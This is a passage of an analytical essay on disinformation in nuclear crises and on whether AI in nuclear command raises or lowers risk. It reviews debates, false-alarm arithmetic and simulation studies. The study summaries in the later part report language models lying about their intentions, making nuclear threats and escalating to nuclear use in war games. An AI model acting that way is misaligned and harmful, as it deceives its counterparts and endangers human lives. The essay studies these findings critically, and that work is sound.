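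The India-Pakistan crisis of May 2025 is a better test of Rodgers's claim about offence, because both countries have nuclear weapons. After gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir, India struck nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistan-administered Kashmir on 7 May. The two sides fought with missiles, drones and artillery until a ceasefire on 10 May. *Conflict in the Age of Algorithms* (Khan, Khan and colleagues, 2026) argues that rumours spread easily in such crises because reliable information is scarce and social media algorithms promote whatever holds people's attention.

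Researchers at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue tracked false claims on X for *Missiles and misinformation* (2025). One AI-altered video showed the Pakistani military's spokesman, Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, admitting that India had shot down two Pakistani jets. The two most popular copies had about 1.2 million views between them, and neither received a Community Note, the user-written correction that X attaches to misleading posts. A fake video of Donald Trump threatening to "erase Pakistan" received a Note within a day. The researchers suggest that Chaudhry's lower profile made the forgery harder to confirm. This is worrying because, in a regional crisis, a forged statement from a local commander could matter more than one from a foreign president.

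Much of the false material did not involve AI. A post claiming that India had reduced the port of Karachi to ashes gained two million views without a correction, and at least ten Indian news channels reported an attack on the port. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *Inside the Misinformation and Disinformation War Between India and Pakistan* (2025) describes AI content as a significant new tactic, but it also documents large amounts of old footage and video-game clips. RNZ (2025) reported that one AI image, of a stadium in Rawalpindi in ruins, drew millions of views. Of the 437 posts the center examined, only 73, or about one in six, carried a Community Note.

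These findings support Rodgers on how fast and how far false information spreads, and even more strongly on domestic amplification, since Indian television made the Karachi story more credible than anonymous accounts could. But in much of the material, Indians or Pakistanis saw claims that their own side was winning, whereas in the foreign campaigns Rodgers studied, Russia tried to divide and confuse its opponents.

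There is also some evidence that a quick official response can counter false information. Jency Jacob, who edits the Indian fact-checking site BOOM, told the Reuters Institute for *Truth is the casualty* that official briefings with images of the strikes had satisfied Indian audiences and reduced their need for fakes. The effect was limited, since Jacob also saw misinformation surge in the early hours of 7 May. This is one editor's impression, but it fits Rodgers's case for declassification and suggests that the advantage of those spreading false information depends partly on how long officials stay silent. Officials can also make matters worse. A Pakistani government account posted a video-game clip in a montage about the conflict, and India did not confirm that it had lost fighter jets until June.

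### From false posts to nuclear decisions

None of this shows that a false post changed a military decision. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate says that disinformation contributed to the escalation in 2025, but does not identify any military order that resulted from it. In Rodgers's Douma case, some of the fake accounts hinted at nuclear escalation if Western countries retaliated against Syria. Those countries did retaliate, and Rodgers does not say whether any official saw the posts.

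His colleague Suzanne Claeys addresses the problem more closely in the 2023 collection, writing that disinformation in a nuclear crisis could make events more ambiguous, reach decision-makers directly and increase public pressure to escalate. She was responding to a chapter by Vipin Narang and Heather Williams, who found that social media can also calm a crisis. In 2019 India claimed to have killed hundreds of militants in an air strike at Balakot in Pakistan, though satellite images showed the target building still standing. Many Indians believed the claim anyway, while Pakistan could point to foreign analysts who thought the strike had missed. Each government could tell its public that it had won, which made it easier to stop. But leaders may believe such stories themselves and take greater risks next time.

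In *AI in the information ecosystem and its impact on nuclear escalation*, the analyst Herb Lin explicitly links AI to nuclear use. In his three hypothetical scenarios, AI distorts leaders' perceptions, contaminates intelligence and confuses the signals nuclear states send one another, according to Drollette (2026) in *Introduction*, the opening article of a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* issue on disinformation. Scenarios can show how a false image might lead to nuclear use, but not how likely that is.

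Drollette also summarises a historical case by Polina Sinovets. In October 2022 Russia claimed that Ukraine was about to detonate a "dirty bomb", which spreads radioactive material with ordinary explosives. Sinovets argues that Vladimir Putin used deepfakes and other disinformation to prepare a justification for using a tactical nuclear weapon. In her account, he wanted to intimidate Ukraine and its allies while 20,000 to 30,000 Russian troops withdrew from part of Kherson. Rodgers does not discuss the episode, but it resembles his account of the laboratory claims, which Russia used as a pretext for its invasion. Fact-checkers can make a pretext less convincing to other people, but they can't change the mind of a leader who already knows it is false.

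## Would AI in nuclear command raise or lower the risk, and who should decide on nuclear use?

Rodgers has made no known statement on AI in NC3 or on human control of nuclear use, so the arguments in the debate around his programme are other people's. Hardly anyone in that debate wants a machine to decide on nuclear use. Participants disagree about how much AI should shape what a president sees and hears before deciding.

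### PONI's debate of January 2025

On 24 January 2025, PONI invited two specialists to debate whether the United States should rely more on AI to enhance decision-making in its NC3 systems. Sarah Mineiro, founder of Tanagra Enterprises and an associate of CSIS's Aerospace Security Project, argued in favor, and Paul Scharre, executive vice president of the Center for a New American Security, argued against. According to CSIS's transcript, Mineiro admitted at the outset that she was probably exaggerating her position for the occasion. She would allow AI almost everywhere in NC3, but not to release nuclear weapons without human supervision.

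Her main argument was that the president would have more of a missile's 25 to 30 minutes of flight in which to think if software could sort the sensor data, classify the threat and work out the flight path sooner. Mineiro added that missile-warning systems already use AI to process signals, and that planners could use it to model and rehearse a crisis. But AI can save only the time that analysis now takes, and she did not say how long that is.

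Scharre replied that AI fails in unfamiliar situations, and that a nuclear crisis would be one. Machine-learning systems learn from examples, and there is no nuclear war data to train them on. Good performance in peacetime could make matters worse by leading officers to trust a system that then failed in a crisis. In 2003 the highly automated Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft while human operators were nominally in control. Scharre contrasted those operators with Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who received an alert of five incoming American missiles in 1983. Petrov thought a real surprise attack would involve far more, and he knew the warning satellites were new, so he reported a malfunction.

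Scharre's general claim that AI cannot adapt to novelty is out of date, since models now solve many problems unlike those they trained on. His point about testing has held up better. Developers improve self-driving cars by putting them on real roads, where some crash. They cannot get that kind of practice in nuclear command, and Scharre did not think accidents there would be tolerable.

The two agreed more than the motion suggested. Scharre accepted AI for designing chips, landing aircraft and spotting mobile missile launchers in images. Mineiro ruled out using generative AI to help draft a nuclear response, and said AI becomes less suitable as the process nears a counter-strike. They still disagreed about using AI to warn of an attack. Scharre thought using AI to predict a surprise attack would be a terrible idea, and doubted that an earlier alert would help leaders who did not know whether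 to believe it.

Audience questions exposed a weakness in Mineiro's case. When someone asked who would be accountable for a failure, she named the person who makes the decision. Heather Williams, the moderator, then asked whether one could always trace responsibility for the information behind that decision, and Mineiro said no. She also had no easy answer to a question about automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily. Scharre said that being able to see why a model reached its answer would make a major difference but was a long way off. A model's own explanation is not enough, because it may not give the real reason.

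Scharre's written position is more mixed than the one he took in the debate. A year before the debate, he and Michael Depp argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (War on the Rocks, 2024) that AI could reduce nuclear risk by improving early warning and making retaliatory forces more resilient. When they reassessed the subject in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (June 2026), they found nuclear AI "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. Some work continued, including on NC3 cybersecurity, but the department was concentrating its AI efforts on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. It had used AI for intelligence and planning in its recent operations in Iran.

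In September, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* described integration as under way and called for new safety reviews in every nuclear-armed country. The two accounts are compatible, because AI integration can be a low priority and still change a system. The case for reviewing that system is strongest before officers come to depend on the software.

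### The arithmetic of false alarms

Whether AI makes warning safer depends partly on whether it makes the same mistakes as the systems that check it. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the chance of a real attack on any given occasion is 1 in 100,000. A sensor always detects a real attack, but it also gives a false alarm 1 time in 1,000. Bayes's rule gives the chance that an alarm is real:

0.00001 ÷ (0.00001 + 0.99999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1 per cent.

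Over a million such occasions, the sensor would detect 10 attacks and raise about 1,000 false alarms. A second sensor of equal quality helps only if its errors are different:

| Sensors reporting an attack | Real attacks per million occasions | False alarms per million occasions | Chance the alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 10 | about 1,000 | 1% |
| Two, with independent errors | 10 | about 1 | 91% |
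| Two, sharing one error in ten | 10 | about 101 | 9% |
| Two, sharing every error | 10 | about 1,000 | 1% |

American missile warning checks satellite data against radar data, which works because the two systems tend to fail for different reasons. AI could undermine this check if one model processed the data from both, or if two models had learned from the same simulated attacks. A second confirmation would then give officers little additional evidence that an attack was real.

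AI could also help by reducing false alarms. If a model cut a single sensor's false alarms to 1 in 10,000, the chance that an alarm was real would rise from 1 per cent to about 9 per cent, though a second independent sensor would raise it far more.

The result also depends on what officers believed beforehand. If a conventional war had already raised the chance of a nuclear attack to 1 in 100, a single alarm from the original sensor would be about 91 per cent likely to be real. Officers would have good reason to believe it, but the fighting might also be causing sensor errors that the designers had never tested for. Petrov had reason to doubt his alarm, because a fault was a more likely explanation for five missiles than an American first strike. Software could make the same allowance only if it could detect that the size of the attack was implausible.

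### Simulated crises

Some analysts want AI to help with strategy as well as warning. The Heritage Foundation's *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* argues that the Pentagon should use large language models to understand how conflicts might escalate. Three experiments are relevant to what could happen if it did, although the first tested people rather than models.

In early 2023, CSIS's Futures Lab ran an experiment for *Algorithmic Stability* in which 29 people with at least ten years' experience in national security advised a fictional nuclear state in a crisis over an ally. The researchers scripted the rival's moves, which ended with conventional strikes on early-warning radars and intelligence satellites. They randomly divided the players into two groups. One knew how far the rival had built AI into its military and government, while the other knew only that it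 had AI.

In the last round, players who knew less about the rival's AI chose more aggressive conventional responses, but the groups did not differ significantly in their overall strategy or in how likely they thought nuclear escalation was. Players in both groups also worried that the rival's AI might misread extra surveillance flights. Some feared that cutting the rival's communications would leave its software giving advice based on old information, a danger similar to blinding a warning satellite.

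The researchers concluded that AI was as likely to stabilise a crisis as to destabilise it, but the game can't support that conclusion. With 29 players, it could easily have missed a moderate effect, and no group faced a rival without AI. The players also had no AI adviser, so the game provides little evidence of how officers would respond to one.

In December 2026 the Futures Lab and the company Scale AI released a benchmark that tests the models directly. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight language models 151 expert-written scenarios, half of them about escalation. They varied the country each model was advising and sometimes added sentences that increased the pressure for a nuclear strike. They gave each model every version five times and collected about 380,000 answers.

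In the escalation scenarios, the models chose nuclear threats or nuclear use in 8 to 23 per cent of answers, depending on the model. Nearly all of these were threats, and every model chose nuclear use less than 2 per cent of the time. The models' inconsistency is more worrying, because an officer who asked only once would not know that asking again might produce different advice. A model's five answers all agreed for only 43 per cent of escalation prompts, and for 24 per cent they included both nuclear and non-nuclear recommendations.

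Models also chose a nuclear option more often when advising North Korea (31 per cent of the time) than when advising the United States (10 per cent). Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because the two countries have different nuclear strategies. They did not put the questions to human experts, so they cannot say whether people would have been more restrained or consistent. Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) warns against using the results to rank models for nuclear decision support.

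In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) of King's College London had three AI models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides announced an intention, which could be a lie, and chose an action without seeing the other's choice. The simulation occasionally replaced an action with a more extreme one to represent an accident.

In King's College London's summary of the study, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), Payne says that tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95 per cent of games. The 95 per cent in the headline is a different result, the share of games in which both sides made nuclear signals such as alerts or threats. Full-scale nuclear war was much rarer, occurring three times. Gemini 3 Flash chose it deliberately once. In the other two cases, simulated accidents pushed GPT-5.2's already extreme choices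 to the maximum.

GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline. The scenarios differed in other ways, so time pressure may not explain the whole change. The result is still relevant to NC3 because a missile warning also imposes a deadline.

GPT-5.2 almost never chose nuclear use in the CSIS benchmark. Payne's games gave it more chances to do so, because they lasted about 16 turns on average. But even a 2 per cent chance on every turn would lead to nuclear use in only about 28 per cent of games, and GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in 64 per cent. The form of the contest probably also mattered, since every game had a winner, most ended in a knockout, and no model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering.

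AI Frontiers objects that such studies test AI on a decision no government would give it. It argues that leaders do not hand over their most important decisions, and that authoritarian rulers have even less reason to. It cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related procurement requests from China's military, none of which sought AI for nuclear decisions. The objection is a good reason not to treat Payne's figures as a forecast. It is weaker against studying models that staff might use to prepare options, which is the use that concerns Jensen and colleagues. They acknowledge, however, that their multiple-choice format does not approximate real use.

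AI Frontiers also endorses a newspaper headline that called AI models more willing than humans to start a nuclear war. Payne's tournament had no human players, so it cannot support that comparison.

### Promises of human control

In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The Biden-Xi statement of November 2024 includes China but is narrower, since it does not mention the information a leader relies on. A new president can abandon the review or the statement, but Section 1638, Congress's call for a human in the loop, is harder to discard.

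Jensen and colleagues count seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, as having promised human control in some form. Perry World House, a University of Pennsylvania institute, points out in *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) that governments have disavowed automated launch without formally committing to renounce it. The institute thinks an agreement could keep pace with the technology, because militaries take years to absorb new AI.

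The promises may be less secure than they look. Payne cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that automation can make a nuclear threat more credible because it reduces human control. A government that feared losing its leaders in a first strike might find that attractive. The Soviet Union developed a partly automated "dead hand" system for launching its weapons.

Even if every government kept a promise of human control, that wouldn't settle what a person must be able to do for the control to be real. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) makes "meaningful human control" the first of its five principles and applies it to decision-making processes as well as the final order. The Patriot operators had formal authority but, in Scharre's account, did not understand enough to use it. Slovic and Lin (2026) warn in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent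 to start a nuclear war* that AI could amplify leaders' blind spots and overwhelm them with information in a crisis. Poisoned public evidence could add to the confusion.

Scharre called China's agreement with Biden a huge diplomatic win and said the next step was to work out what it meant in practice. Given the false-alarm arithmetic, one place to start would be to ensure that officers can compare an AI-generated warning with at least one source that the same software has not processed, and that they have the authority to reject the warning.

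### Rodgers's proposal on missile tests

Rodgers's closest proposal to this debate is about launch notices rather than AI. It appears in his July 2026 commentary with Bonny Lin and Leon Li on China's missile test. The three write that the test resembled a real attack in several ways and that others might misread it. The missile came from waters where China protects its missile submarines, flew a realistic path and may have crossed the Philippines. China gave the United States and Japan only a few hours' notice, and Australia about 23 hours.

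Their title calls for a launch notification agreement, and they want China to follow an existing one, the Hague Code of Conduct. The code is a political agreement whose members, about 140 of them, promise to tell one another before they launch ballistic missiles. A notice gives the launch area, direction and general class of missile, so that warning officers know what to expect. The three write that the code requires at least 24 hours' notice.

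That appears to be a mistake. The Arms Control Association's *China Tests Submarine-Launched Missile in Pacific* reports that the code has no 24-hour standard, although its members have privately discussed and recommended one. The standard does appear in a 1988 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union and a 2009 agreement between China and Russia. The correction helps Rodgers's case, because China has already agreed with Russia to follow the rule he wants it to follow more widely.

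In August, the United States and 40 other countries took up the demand, calling for at least 24 hours' notice of long-range launches, according to OODA Loop's *After China's missile test, US and allies demand 24-hour warning next time*. China defended the advance notice it had given of its missile test. A defence ministry spokesperson said the notice had shown China's openness, according to Xinhua's *China's notification of submarine missile launch test shows openness, transparency* (2026).

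Rodgers, Lin and Li say that proper notice would have no downsides for China. But they also describe secrecy as a key part of its nuclear strategy, which suggests that Beijing would see a drawback in any rule that limited its discretion. The drawback would be small, since a notice does not reveal how many missiles China has or how well they work. The benefit would also be limited, because although notice makes a peacetime test less likely to cause alarm, it would not help officers interpret an unannounced launch during a war.
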